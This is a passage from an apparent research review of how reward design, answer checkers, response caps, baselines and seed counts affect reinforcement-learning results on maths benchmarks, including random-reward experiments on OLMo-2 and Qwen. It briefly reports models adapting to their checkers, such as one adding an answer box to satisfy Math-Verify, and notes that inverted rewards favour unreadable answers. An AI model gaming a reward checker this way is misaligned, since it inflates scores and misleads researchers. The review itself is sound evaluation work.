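
Rule-based checkers reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99 per cent of the maths answers that such checkers accept are correct, but they reject between 7 and 14 per cent of correct answers on average. In the same audit, widely used checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently, depending on which of four configurations was used. Generated arithmetic avoids harder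 cases, such as equivalent algebraic formulas, but a checker still has to recognise that 1/2 equals 0.5 and that "$1,200" means 1200.

### Finding the answer in the response

The program must first identify which number in the response is the answer. Mao and colleagues use two extraction rules. The strict rule accepts only a number on a separate line after the required marker. The lenient rule tries, in order, a number after the marker, an annotated equation, a phrase that announces an answer, and the last number in the response.

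In one of the problems, Victor buys three pages at $8 each and pays $84, and the task is to work out his change. A trained model calculated that the pages cost $24 and ended its answer by giving the change as $60. This answer counts as right under the lenient rule but wrong under the strict one, because the marker is missing. The same model scored 86.5 per cent with the lenient rule and zero with the strict one.

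The same pattern appeared in the main series of OLMo-2 runs with random rewards, where 15 runs finished with a lenient score of at least 50 per cent. Under the strict rule, all 15 scored below 50 per cent and 11 scored zero. One of those 11 had a lenient score of 89.5 per cent and included the marker in 98 per cent of its responses, but evidently not in the required layout. A strict score of zero is therefore weak evidence of poor arithmetic.

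The lenient rule can mark correct answers wrong. A base model often answers the question, then writes another and starts on that, so the last number in the response belongs to the wrong problem. When Mao and colleagues cut off the text at the first sign of a new problem, the score of an untrained checkpoint of OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo-2, rose from 15.5 to 53 per cent.

In another experiment, they trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints with random rewards on the same stored responses and scored them in two ways. One score applied the lenient rule to the whole response, and the other applied it only to the text before the next "Question:". The table shows the percentage accuracy before training and the average accuracy of 16 runs after training.

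| Checkpoint | Whole response: before | After | Up to next question: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 2.5 | 3.1 | 41.5 | 28.8 |
| Early mid-training | 13.5 | 18.0 | 14.5 | 38.4 |

Which checkpoint starts ahead depends on the scoring rule. Under one rule, the first checkpoint barely changes and the second gains 4.5 points, while under the other, the first loses almost 13 points and the second gains 24. Mao and colleagues treat the shorter extract as a diagnostic and have not validated it as a scorer, but 2.5 per cent is hard to defend as a measure of what the first checkpoint could do.

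This also affects runs with correct rewards. The end-of-pretraining checkpoint's score on whole responses rose from 2.5 per cent to an average of 82 per cent when it was trained with correct rewards. If its fair starting score was 41.5 per cent, about half of that gain may have come from learning to stop after the first answer. The trained models' complete outputs are not available, so nobody can rescore them to check.

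### Response caps

A response cap limits how many tokens the model may write. Mao and colleagues set it at 96 for the arithmetic problems, in both training and testing. This is enough to answer a short word problem but tight for a model that explains every step. Wu and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens when they measured starting scores on maths benchmarks.

If a response reaches the cap before its final answer, the strict rule gives it 0 and the lenient rule usually takes an intermediate result as the answer. Rewarding correct answers then favours responses short enough to finish, so a model can raise its score by leaving out explanation without getting better at arithmetic. If a model answers and then begins a new question, the cap also determines where the text stops, and therefore which number comes last.

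Researchers can leave unfinished responses out of the update instead of scoring them as wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that this helps when the cap is low but not when it is high. Leaving them out removes a misleading penalty from training, but the test score still depends on the cap. Testing the model with a much higher cap, both before and after training, would show how much of the gain came from finishing within the original cap.

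### When format looks like arithmetic

Suppose the program can read an answer in 40 per cent of responses, and half of those answers are right, so the score is 20 per cent. If training raises the readable share to 90 per cent and half of the readable answers are still right, the score more than doubles to 45 per cent, although the model calculates no better.

The same change in format raises the score less on harder problems. If only a tenth of the readable answers are right, the score rises from 4 to 9 per cent. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' results with random and wrong rewards on RandomCalculation, where the gains were small and unstable and faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten. They attribute these gains to format learning. Counting the readable answers would test that explanation directly.

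A graded reward can make the effect larger. The formula needs a number, so a response without one naturally gets 0. On a problem with a large answer, a model's reward then rises from 0 to almost 0.5 once it learns to put any number of about the right size in the box.

Format can also bias the comparison between correct and random rewards. If the correct reward requires a particular layout, it trains the model to use that layout as well as to do the arithmetic. A random reward trains neither, and the model may come to use the layout less often. In the experiment with stored responses, random rewards reduced the share of the mid-training checkpoint's responses with an answer marker or box from 93.5 to 51.8 per cent. Its strict score fell from 7.0 to 2.6 per cent while its lenient score rose. A comparison based only on strict scores would have exaggerated the advantage of correct rewards.

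### What to report

Researchers who train on a graded reward should also report accuracy within a stated tolerance, since the mean reward can rise even if the model gets no more answers right. They should score the same responses both strictly, requiring the specified answer format, and leniently, without that requirement. They should also report the share of responses that contain a readable answer. If the lenient score rises while the strict score stays flat, the model has probably not learned the format. If only the strict score rises, the model has probably learned the format and little else.

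Researchers should also report the cap on response length, along with the average length and the share of responses that reach the cap, before and after training. If the score rises while that share falls sharply, they should repeat the test with a higher cap. Saving every response takes little storage and lets others apply a new extraction rule to the responses from both the starting model and the trained model.

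Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the checker's version and settings and measuring how often it wrongly accepts or rejects the model's own answers, both at the start and at the end of training. The second measurement is necessary because models adapt to their checkers. In one case they cite, a model learned to add an answer box to satisfy Math-Verify, a common checking program. For generated arithmetic, reading about a hundred responses from each reward condition by hand would catch any large error of this kind. Errors that affect only a few per cent of responses take a larger sample to detect, and they matter when the conditions differ by only a few points.

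## Choosing the reward conditions and the baselines

A rise in accuracy under correct rewards is hard to interpret on its own. Researchers compare it with the results of training copies of the model under other rewards, and with the model's accuracy in a fair test before reinforcement learning.

### How much each reward reveals

Five reward conditions are common, and they differ in how much a reward reveals about whether the response was right. Mutual information measures this as the average reduction in uncertainty about correctness, in bits, from knowing the reward. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's responses to a problem are right, 40 per cent give the same wrong answer, 20 per cent give other wrong answers and 10 per cent contain no readable answer. Before the reward is known, the uncertainty about correctness is 0.88 bits.

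| Condition | What earns a 1 | Share rewarded | Uses the answer key | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 30% | Yes | 0.88 |
| Inverted | Anything else | 70% | Yes | 0.88 |
| Majority-incorrect | The most common wrong answer | 40% | Yes | 0.28 |
| Format-only | Any readable answer | 90% | No | 0.05 |
| Random | A coin toss | 50% | No | 0 |

An inverted reward carries as much information as a correct one, since subtracting either from 1 gives the other. Under GRPO it reverses the sign of every advantage, so training pushes the model toward wrong answers. This condition tests whether the updates are strong enough to change the model. If the score falls under inverted rewards, a flat score under random rewards is not just the result of a tiny learning rate.

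Wu and colleagues define the inverted reward in the usual way, as 1 minus the correct reward. Under this definition, a response with no readable answer would earn the full inverted reward, because its correct reward is normally 0. A model could therefore earn the full reward by no longer using the answer box, and its test score would collapse even if its arithmetic were intact. Rewarding only readable wrong answers avoids this problem.

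With majority-incorrect rewards, every response that receives a 1 is wrong, but a response that receives a 0 can be right or wrong. In the example, half of the unrewarded responses are right. Researchers also need the answer key to find problems on which the model's most common answer is wrong, and these problems are harder than average. The runs with correct and random rewards should use the same subset of problems, or the comparison will mix the effect of the reward with the effect of the problems.

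Two responses with long decimal answers will seldom match exactly, so a researcher might apply the graded formula to the wrong answer instead of requiring a match. If the wrong answer is 8600 and the true value is about 8586, a response with the true value would earn 0.499 and a response of 4300 would earn 0.25. The reward meant to favor wrong answers would then teach the model roughly how large the correct answer should be.

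A format-only reward doesn't use the answer key, but it still carries a little information about whether an answer is right, because a checker can't mark an unreadable answer right. The amount grows when many responses are unreadable. If 40 per cent are readable and half of those are right, the reward carries 0.32 bits. A format-only run helps show how much of the gain from correct rewards comes from presentation, since a correct reward also requires a readable answer.

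Only the random condition removes correctness from the reward entirely. It needs a fresh coin toss for every response and no bonus for good layout, because a bonus would make it partly a format reward. A reward probability of 0.5 gives the most groups with mixed rewards, but in groups of four, the size that Mao and colleagues use, one group in eight on average still gets four equal tosses and produces no update.

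### A theorem about random rewards

Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards provide no feedback about correctness. Let X be the training problem, C whether the model's response to it is correct, R the reward and H everything that happened earlier in training. If R is a coin toss independent of the problem, the response and the history, then

$$I(R;C\mid H,X)=0$$

Someone who already knows the problem and the training history learns nothing from the reward about whether the response is right. This follows almost immediately from the independence of the toss. By the same theorem, a stronger result also holds: if nothing else in training depends on the answer key, replacing the key does not change the probability of any possible course of training.

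The proof compares two runs with the same starting weights, problems and random numbers. Suppose the answer key gives 57 for the first problem in one run and 58 in the other. Both models write the same response, because the key affects neither the weights nor the sampling. Both get the same reward from the same toss, so they make the same update and start the second step with identical weights. The same argument applies to every later step, so the two runs end with the same model.

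An arithmetic question completely determines its answer, so given the question, the final weights contain no further information about the answer. Mao and colleagues do not use this statement because it would be just as true of a model trained on correct rewards.

The theorem covers only the reward and any other use of the answer key during training. The prompts still give the model information about the task by presenting it as a maths problem, asking for reasoning and specifying the form of the answer. In a programming experiment by Mao and colleagues, each prompt even included one of the tests that the program had to pass.

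The model also trains on its own responses, which may contain sound methods from pretraining. Random rewards carry no information about which methods are sound, but the updates may still make some of the sound ones more common. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the score will stay flat. A rise in the score also doesn't show that the model had the complete skill before training.

Mao and colleagues chose their learning rate and one other setting after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs. The answer key helped them choose these settings, although it played no part in the later random updates.

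Researchers can easily let the answer key influence a random-reward run, for example by dropping problems that the model always solves or by stopping when validation accuracy peaks. A run that starts with a few informative rewards, whether correct or inverted, is also not a pure random-reward control. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues gave five runs correct rewards for 50 steps and random rewards for the remaining 450. Three of these runs finished more than ten points above their starting scores, compared with none of the five runs that began with 50 steps of inverted rewards. With so few runs, the difference could be chance.

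### Keeping the other settings equal

Ideally, only the reward differs between conditions. But in the main comparison by Mao and colleagues, the random-reward runs also include a term in the training objective, with a weight of 0.01, that the correct-reward runs leave out. As implemented, this term slightly pushes down the probability of every token the model has just sampled, regardless of the starting model's probabilities, even though it resembles the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

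The term does not use the answer key, so the theorem still holds. But the difference between the two conditions now includes any effect of the term. That effect is unlikely to account for gaps of 70 points, though it could matter for gaps of five.

The training algorithm also has to be the same across the runs being compared. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues built a problem with two actions that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older, simpler algorithm, behaved as expected. A result for random rewards under GRPO may therefore not hold under another algorithm.

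### A fair score for the untrained model

A badly chosen prompt can make the untrained model look much weaker than it is. Wu and colleagues tested several models on MATH-500 with and without each model's official chat template. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with greedy decoding.

| Model | Without template | With template | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2 | 50.6 | −21.6 |
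| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6 | 40.0 | −27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 82.2 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8 | 72.2 | −0.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 38.8 | −4.8 |

Removing the template improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.6 points, almost the same as the 21.4 points that Shao and colleagues gained by training with random rewards. Their random-reward run rose from 49.4 to 70.8 per cent, slightly below the untrained model's score without the template. Their run with correct rewards ended at 78.5 per cent, about six points above that score. The comparison is rough because the two groups' test settings may have differed in other ways, but it leaves a much smaller gain to attribute to training.

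Wu and colleagues conclude that the model mostly adapted to the template, and they treat this as a sign of memory recall. The figures support the conclusion about adaptation but not the one about recall, because a model that reasoned well without the template and badly with it would recover in the same way.

A baseline can be low because of the template, but also because the base model ignores the required answer format. For the second problem, Chandak and colleagues suggest few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question so that the model can copy their format. They concede that comparing a trained model without examples to an untrained one with them is not entirely fair, but argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a method that requires no training. This is a reasonable minimum standard, and solved examples are easy to generate for arithmetic.

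Base models pose a deeper problem because pretraining rewards plausible text, whether or not it is correct. *Position* (2025) describes a base model that continued a multiple-choice question with the wrong option, "C", and then explained why that option was wrong. A checker that reads only the first letter would count this as a reasoning failure, although the full text reads more like a lesson about a common mistake. Almost any training that makes such a model answer directly could raise its score.

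Researchers need two scores from the model before training. Comparing the trained model with the score under the training prompt shows how much performance changed during training, and comparing it with the score under the best simple prompt shows whether training achieved more than prompting could. Researchers can choose the simple prompt on a separate batch of generated problems, then test the trained model with both prompts. If its advantage over the untrained model disappears under the simple prompt, it has mainly learned to cope with the training prompt's template.

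### What repeated sampling can show

Even with a good prompt, one answer per problem does not show everything the untrained model can do, so researchers also report its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over the problems. Two models with the same average accuracy can have very different pass@k values. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each problem, its pass@16 is 81 per cent. If it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@16 is only 10 per cent. Training can reinforce correct answers on many more problems in the first model.

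Pass@k depends on how the researchers sample. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so extra attempts add nothing. A higher temperature produces more variety and often more mistakes. Guessing also inflates the figure. If the answers are whole numbers from 1 to 20, a model that guesses uniformly at random has a pass@16 of 56 per cent.

For RandomCalculation, Wu and colleagues instead use Max@16, the best reward in 16 attempts. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of giving an answer that earns about 1, and otherwise gives one of roughly the right size that earns 0.49, its mean reward is 0.52 but its expected Max@16 is 0.78.

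A trained model whose ordinary reward exceeds Max@16 does better in one attempt than the untrained model's best of 16. Wu and colleagues report this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B under correct rewards but not for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Exceeding Max@16 is a demanding test because picking the best of 16 responses requires the answer key.

Beating the old pass@16 in a single attempt doesn't prove that the model learned a new operation. Suppose a model gets each of ten steps right 70 per cent of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem in 2.8 per cent of attempts, and its pass@16 is 37 per cent. If training raises its reliability on each step to 95 per cent, it solves 60 per cent of problems in one attempt, even though it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

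### Seeds and the best run

A seed is the number that starts a run's random-number generators. Changing it changes the sampled responses and, under random rewards, the coin tosses. Results can vary so much between seeds that even eight runs can miss a large improvement. Mao and colleagues trained the final mid-training checkpoint of OLMo-2 with random rewards, starting from about 20.5 per cent on synthetic word problems. Their first eight runs ended between 0 and 23.5 per cent, but when they ran 24 more seeds, two reached 75.5 and 78 per cent.

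Over all 32 runs, the mean was 14 per cent and the median 6.75 per cent, both below the starting score. Three runs gained more than ten points, and 15 ended at or below 5 per cent. So random rewards usually harmed this model and occasionally helped it a great deal. Readers can't see this from the mean or the best run, so the only adequate report is a list or plot of every run.

Eight runs can miss a rare success. If the true rate is 3 in 32, eight runs will contain no success about 45 per cent of the time. Runs with correct rewards vary too. Four such runs from one pretraining checkpoint ended at 66.5, 72.5, 1.5 and 57 per cent, so a researcher who had run only the third seed would have concluded that the method failed.

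The best score in a set of runs tends to rise with the number of runs. In their main arithmetic comparison, Mao and colleagues used four seeds for correct rewards and eight for random ones at each OLMo-2 checkpoint, which gave the random condition more chances at a high score. Test noise also inflates the best score. If eight equally good models score about 50 per cent on 200 problems, with independent errors, the best will appear about five points better than it is. Retesting the chosen model on a new batch of generated problems removes the bias from test noise.

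Selecting runs by test score also lets information about the correct answers into an experiment designed to exclude it. Picking one of eight runs takes three yes-or-no answers, so the choice can add up to three bits of information about the answer key. For N candidates, the limit is log₂ N bits. Choosing among five evaluation points in each of eight runs gives 40 candidates and a limit of 5.3 bits. The choice of evaluation point matters in practice. Of the 96 random-reward runs from mid-training checkpoints, 35 reached 50 per cent at some evaluation, but only 15 were still at that level at the end.

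Three bits are far too few to encode the answers to 200 problems. But they do not limit how much selection can raise the reported score, since one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one. The best run is good evidence that random-reward training can reach the reported score, but researchers need the mean of all the runs to learn whether such training helps on average.

### A second model family

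A result from one model may reflect its particular pretraining. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several surprising claims about reinforcement learning, including that one training example can work as well as a whole dataset and that rewards need not be very accurate. The other Wu group, which introduced RandomCalculation, reports that such claims are based mostly on Qwen2.5 models and seldom hold for models like Llama.

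For an experiment on a Qwen model, a Llama or OLMo model is a better addition than a second Qwen model, which may share the first one's pretraining data and behaviors. The added model should start with similar accuracy, because otherwise a difference in the effect of random rewards could just reflect a difference in ability. With generated arithmetic, researchers can easily match starting accuracy by giving the weaker model shorter expressions.

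The second model also needs its own run with correct rewards. If it doesn't improve with those, we learn little from its failure to improve with random rewards. If both model families respond alike, the result is less likely to depend on one developer's data, although two families are still a small sample.

### Reading the pattern of results

The table assumes fresh problems, matched settings and several runs per condition. "Up" means the mean score on held-out problems rises clearly above a fair baseline. If scores rise in only a few random runs, the result fits none of these rows and the experiment needs more seeds.

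| Pattern | What it supports | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct up, random flat | The gain depends on the reward's information about correctness. | That the model learned a new skill, or that contamination caused gains from random rewards on an older benchmark. |
| Correct and random both up | Training can raise the score without feedback on correctness or recall of stored answers. | That correct rewards add nothing, or that the model calculates better rather than presenting its answers better. |
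| Neither up | The problems may be too hard or too easy, or the training settings may be unsuitable. | That the model had memorised older benchmarks, or that it cannot learn from correct rewards. |
| Inverted up | The reward may favour something useful besides wrong answers, or the checker may be rejecting right ones. | That wrong answers teach arithmetic, or that the reward carried no information about correctness. |

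## The 2025 experiment in which only correct rewards gave steady gains

In July 2025, Wu and colleagues used RandomCalculation to test whether spurious rewards still improve a Qwen model on problems it cannot have seen. Only correct rewards gave steady gains. They concluded that the gains from spurious rewards on MATH-500 came mainly from contamination, not from the model's strength in maths. The training results are fairly convincing, but this conclusion does not follow from them.

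### The training runs

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for about 300 steps under each reward, using 700 problems from either the five-step or the ten-step set and keeping the other 300 for validation. They compared the graded correct reward with random (a fair coin toss), majority-incorrect and inverted rewards. They also trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct but plot its results only for the ten-step set.

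| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 5 steps | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 10 steps | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rises steadily, past Max@16 | Rises steadily, past Max@16 | Stays below Max@16 |
| Random | Small, unstable gain at most | Little or no gain | Falls below the untrained model |
| Majority-incorrect | Small, unstable gain at most | Little or no gain | Falls below the untrained model |
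| Inverted | Collapses quickly | Collapses quickly | Falls below the untrained model |

The table describes the results in words because Wu and colleagues plot them as curves of mean reward and do not list final values. Readers have to judge from the plots how small a "marginal" gain is. With 300 validation problems, the standard error of a mean reward can be as large as 0.03, so the smallest changes may be noise.

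The strongest result is that Qwen's reward rose past Max@16, the untrained model's best reward in 16 attempts. Llama's did not, which is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues take this as an indirect sign that Qwen is better at maths, which is probably true. But Max@16 also depends on how much a model's answers vary between attempts, so it can be very different for two models with the same mean reward.

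To illustrate the gains, they print one response from Qwen after 300 steps with correct rewards. The problem is

$$18^2\Big/\frac{34}{8}+\frac{89}{4}-\frac{49}{9}\cdot\frac{56}{4}+62^2$$

The reference answer is 3866.26307189542, and the model gave 3866.263071895425. The printed working leaves out the division of 324 by 4.25, the product of 49/9 and 56/4, and the subtraction of that product, but the intermediate values it includes are correct to about 15 digits.

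Wu and colleagues considered a perfect score virtually impossible, but this response would have passed a right-or-wrong checker with a tolerance of one in a million. One success doesn't show how often the model could do this, especially before training, but it suggests that a right-or-wrong reward was worth trying on shorter expressions. Such a run would have been easier to compare with MATH-500.

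### How much each condition can tell us

The collapse under inverted rewards shows that the updates were strong enough to change the model. Wu and colleagues make the stronger claim that inverted rewards erode the model's mathematical reasoning. But the inverted reward also favours unreadable answers, so the model may only have stopped giving answers in the required form. A count of readable answers at the end of the run would show whether it had.

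The flat result under majority-incorrect rewards is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a response must match a particular wrong answer exactly to earn a reward, matches will be rare when the answers are long decimals. Most groups would then contain only zero rewards and produce no update, so the model would change little. Wu and colleagues do not explain how they decided whether two long decimals matched.

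Random rewards don't have this problem, so the comparison between correct and random rewards carries most of the weight.

The paper does not report the number of seeds. The plots in the AAAI version, published in March 2026, label two runs with random rewards as separate trials and show a single curve for each of the other rewards. The "steady" gains under correct rewards therefore apparently come from one run on each set. The same outcome on both sets makes a fluke unlikely, but it is little evidence of how often such training fails. Mao and colleagues had one failure in four runs when they trained one OLMo-2 checkpoint with correct rewards.

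The two random-reward runs support "no reliable improvement" at most, because they are too few to rule out an occasional large gain. In the OLMo-2 experiment, three of 32 random-reward runs gained more than ten points. If Qwen had the same success rate on RandomCalculation, there would be an 82 per cent chance of seeing no such gain in two runs. Whether Qwen's rate would be similar is unknown.

### The same rewards on MATH-500

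For comparison, Wu and colleagues repeated Shao and colleagues' experiment on MATH-500 with correct, random and majority-incorrect rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved clearly under all three. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gained very little, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct eventually got worse under the two spurious rewards. Their plots include no MATH-500 run with inverted rewards.

Together, the two experiments seem to point to contamination. With random rewards, the same model improves on a benchmark it has partly memorised but not on one it cannot have memorised. Wu and colleagues write that this directly implies contamination and rules out the model's strength at maths as the explanation.

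The experiment's baseline complicates the contrast between MATH-500 and RandomCalculation. Most of the gain on MATH-500 disappears when scores are compared with the untrained model's score without the chat template. The experiment uses the same baseline on RandomCalculation, where random rewards add little to it.

Random rewards therefore add little to a fair baseline on either benchmark. The gain on MATH-500 is large mostly because the template had lowered the starting score by 21.6 points. Explaining why RandomCalculation shows no such gain requires knowing how much the template lowered the score there. If it lowered the score on ten-step problems by only a few points, random rewards had little lost performance to restore, whether or not the problems were new.

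### How much the responses changed

Wu and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence for memorisation. They compared the model's responses before and after training, reasoning that a model that retrieves a memorised solution will write much the same text both times.

The first measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them, and divides its length by the length of the text. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.

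| Training reward | MATH-500 | RandomCalculation, 5 steps | RandomCalculation, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
| Random | 0.601 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| Majority-incorrect | 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

The second measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token. If P(v) is one model's probability for token v and Q(v) the other's, then

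$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is 0 when the two models agree completely. Wu and colleagues report that it was significantly lower on MATH-500 than on RandomCalculation. Their plots go up to 0.03, which is about the divergence between a 50–50 and a 62–38 choice between two tokens. Average changes of this size are modest, but they can still lead to very different texts, because once a response departs from the original at one word, everything after it may differ.

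Both measures show that the model's responses changed less on MATH-500. The question is whether memorisation is the reason.

#### Long decimals and other causes of low similarity

Long decimals must lower ROUGE-L somewhat, because a number rounded to four places in one response and ten in another counts as two different words, even when the method is the same. If the decimals never matched and the rest of the text overlapped as much as on MATH-500, where the score was 0.60, decimals would have to make up about 58 per cent of the text to bring the score down to 0.25.

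Decimals make up less than a tenth of the printed response to the five-step problem above, by a rough count. This is only one response, and it seems to leave out some working, but decimals alone probably don't explain the gap. Replacing every calculated number with the same placeholder and computing ROUGE-L again would test this directly.

Errors are a more likely cause. Two correct solutions to a problem tend to pass through the same values, while wrong solutions can have errors in different places. The untrained model solves most of MATH-500 and makes more mistakes as the expressions in RandomCalculation get longer. Higher similarity on MATH-500 could therefore reflect higher accuracy, which could come from memory or skill. Comparing only problems that the model solved both before and after training would remove much of this effect.

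The training data may matter even more. In the RandomCalculation runs, the model trained on 700 problems with the same instruction and form as the validation problems, whereas in the MATH-500 runs it trained on a separate and much more varied collection. A model's responses probably change most on the kind of problem it has just trained on.

Wu and colleagues also omit a useful baseline, the ROUGE-L score between two responses sampled from the untrained model to the same problem. Those responses will differ too, and they may differ more on long calculations than on competition problems. If two of them scored 0.25 on a ten-step problem, the figure for random rewards would mean that training had changed nothing that ROUGE-L could detect.

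KL divergence avoids the problem of texts drifting apart, but a token with a probability close to 1 both before and after training contributes almost nothing to it. The measure will therefore be low wherever both models are confident, whether a model is confident because it has memorized a solution or because it can work one out.

Wu and colleagues also report that responses stayed more similar under spurious rewards than under correct ones. They take this as a sign that spurious rewards lead the model to retrieve answers, while correct rewards lead it to new reasoning paths. But responses also stayed more similar under spurious rewards on both RandomCalculation sets, where the model has no answers to retrieve. A simpler explanation for all three columns of the table is that correct rewards change the model more because they push it in a consistent direction.

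They also argue that the high similarity on MATH-500, which averaged 0.60, counts against Shao and colleagues' explanation that training makes the model write code more often. But that average is compatible with the explanation. The share of responses with code rose from 65 per cent to over 90, so about a quarter of the responses would have switched to code. If those had a similarity of 0.3 and the rest had 0.7, the average would be 0.60.

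### What else differs between the two benchmarks

The different results would be easier to attribute to contamination if MATH-500 and RandomCalculation were otherwise similar, but they differ in almost every respect that could affect training.

| | MATH-500 runs | RandomCalculation runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | A varied maths collection | 700 expressions of the tested length |
| Correct reward | Right or wrong | Graded from 0 to 1 |
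| Result plotted | Accuracy | Mean reward |
| Untrained model | Solves 72.2 per cent without the template | Does worse as expressions get longer |
| Confidence in the numbers of the answer | Mostly high | Often around 0.5 on ten-step problems |
| Known cost of the template | 21.6 points | Plotted, but not given as a number |

The graded reward is the most obvious difference between the experiments but probably not the most important. Both experiments assign random rewards by coin toss, so the graded formula doesn't affect how those runs train the model, only how their results are measured. It would exaggerate an improvement in format and could understate one in arithmetic, since turning a roughly right answer into an exact one adds only about 0.5. A 20-point rise in accuracy might then appear as a rise of 0.1 in mean reward.

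Difficulty is a more serious problem. Random and majority-incorrect rewards gave small gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step problems, although neither set had leaked. If doubling the length of the problems can remove a gain on fresh data, the difference between competition problems and long arithmetic could remove one too. Part of the fading may be noise, given the number of runs, but then the five-step gains may be noise as well.

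Wu and colleagues use the difference in confidence to explain the effect of random rewards. They argue that GRPO's clipping rule favours tokens that already have a high probability, so random rewards should strengthen whatever the model is confident about. They attribute its confidence on MATH-500 to contamination. But a model that had properly learned to solve such problems would also be confident, and the same rule would strengthen its answers. The mechanism therefore predicts gains in both cases and cannot help to show whether the model's confidence comes from contamination or from skill.

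The type of problem may also determine which habits training can strengthen. Shao and colleagues attribute much of the MATH-500 gain to the use of code, and the printed RandomCalculation response contains none. That response is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use code on these problems, because it came from a run with correct rewards, under which code use eventually declined on other problems too. Counting the responses with code before and after the random-reward runs would show whether the model had a habit of using code that training could strengthen.

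Researchers could remove the difference in training data by taking the model that improved on MATH-500 after random rewards and testing it on RandomCalculation without further training. If it improved there as well, recall of MATH-500 answers could not be the whole explanation. An unchanged score would fit contamination better than the current result does, because the same weights would have produced both scores. The two benchmarks would still differ in difficulty.

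### A fresh task that the model can already do

Wu and colleagues reason that if the gains came from the model's strength at math, random rewards should still work on a clean benchmark. That holds only if the model is also strong on the clean benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is strong on MATH-500, which is contaminated, but not on ten-step RandomCalculation, which is clean. The experiment therefore changes both strength and contamination, but Wu and colleagues attribute the result to contamination.

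In *Mirage or Method?*, a different group, Wu and colleagues, argue that a model can do well on a task without having seen the test. They sort model-task pairs by contamination and pass@k. They class Qwen2.5 as strong but possibly contaminated on maths benchmarks. On two parts of KOR-Bench, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, they class the models as strong with no sign of contamination. Given the first 40 per cent of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 8.2 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, but for none of those in KOR-Bench's "Operation" part.

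Generated arithmetic could supply the same comparison with better control. Researchers could choose short expressions with whole-number answers and adjust their length until the untrained model solved about 70 per cent with a good prompt and about 50 per cent with the training template, which are roughly its scores on MATH-500. The correct reward could then mark each answer as right or wrong, as it does on MATH-500. If random rewards raised the score from 50 towards 70 per cent, a gain of that kind could be explained without contamination. If the score stayed at 50 over many seeds, contamination would become much more plausible, because the obvious alternative explanations would be ruled out.

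A related result suggests that a model can improve on newer problems without an answer key. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes training with rewards for response format and length. It reports considerable gains on AIME 2025, LiveMathBench and MinervaMath, which it treats as uncontaminated based on the RandomCalculation group's audit.

Unlike random rewards, these rewards teach the model to finish with an answer in the right place and to keep to a useful length, which can raise a score on any benchmark. The result is therefore evidence that not every gain made without correct answers comes from recall, but it doesn't show that random rewards would have worked.

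In an October 2026 review, Gupta and Joshi list clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations for the spurious gains. They consider the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### What survives the objections

The comparison within RandomCalculation is the most reliable because the runs with correct and random rewards started from the same model and used the same problems, so differences between the benchmarks don't affect it. Correct rewards raised Qwen's mean reward past Max@16 on both sets, while random rewards produced no comparable gain. The model had no stored answers to these problems, so information about how close its answers were must have contributed to the gain. Some of the gain may still reflect better formatting or closer estimates, because the measure is mean reward.

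The experiment also limits how far one can generalise from MATH-500, since random rewards do not reliably make Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at whatever maths it practises. Their benefit depends on the combination of model and problems, so Wu and colleagues are right to recommend uncontaminated benchmarks and several model families. That advice would be sound even if the MATH-500 gains came from a useful habit or a bad template rather than contamination.

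The case for contamination is weaker. The restored benchmark text is good evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500, and memorised answers may well account for some of the gain under random rewards. But the RandomCalculation runs cannot measure that share or rule out the model's strength as an explanation, because none of them used random rewards on fresh problems matched to MATH-500 in difficulty.

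## Experiments in which random rewards helped on fresh problems

In September 2026, Mao and colleagues reported that random rewards raised OLMo-2's score on synthetic word problems by as much as 70 points. They trained the model from many different starting points, on problems easier than the long arithmetic expressions where random rewards did little for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The problems were newly generated, so recall of stored answers cannot explain gains this large. Large gains were uncommon, however, and more than half of the random-reward runs that started from mid-training made the model worse.

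### OLMo-2 at 37 points in its training

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Mao and colleagues used 25 checkpoints from OLMo-2's pretraining, from 5 billion to 3,896 billion tokens, and 12 from the 50 billion tokens of mid-training that followed. From each checkpoint they started four runs with correct rewards and eight with random ones, for a total of 444 runs. All runs used the same 800 training problems and 200 test problems.

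Each of the 500 updates in a run used four responses to a single problem, so a whole run used only 2,000 responses. The updates changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model.

Three checkpoints illustrate the main pattern.

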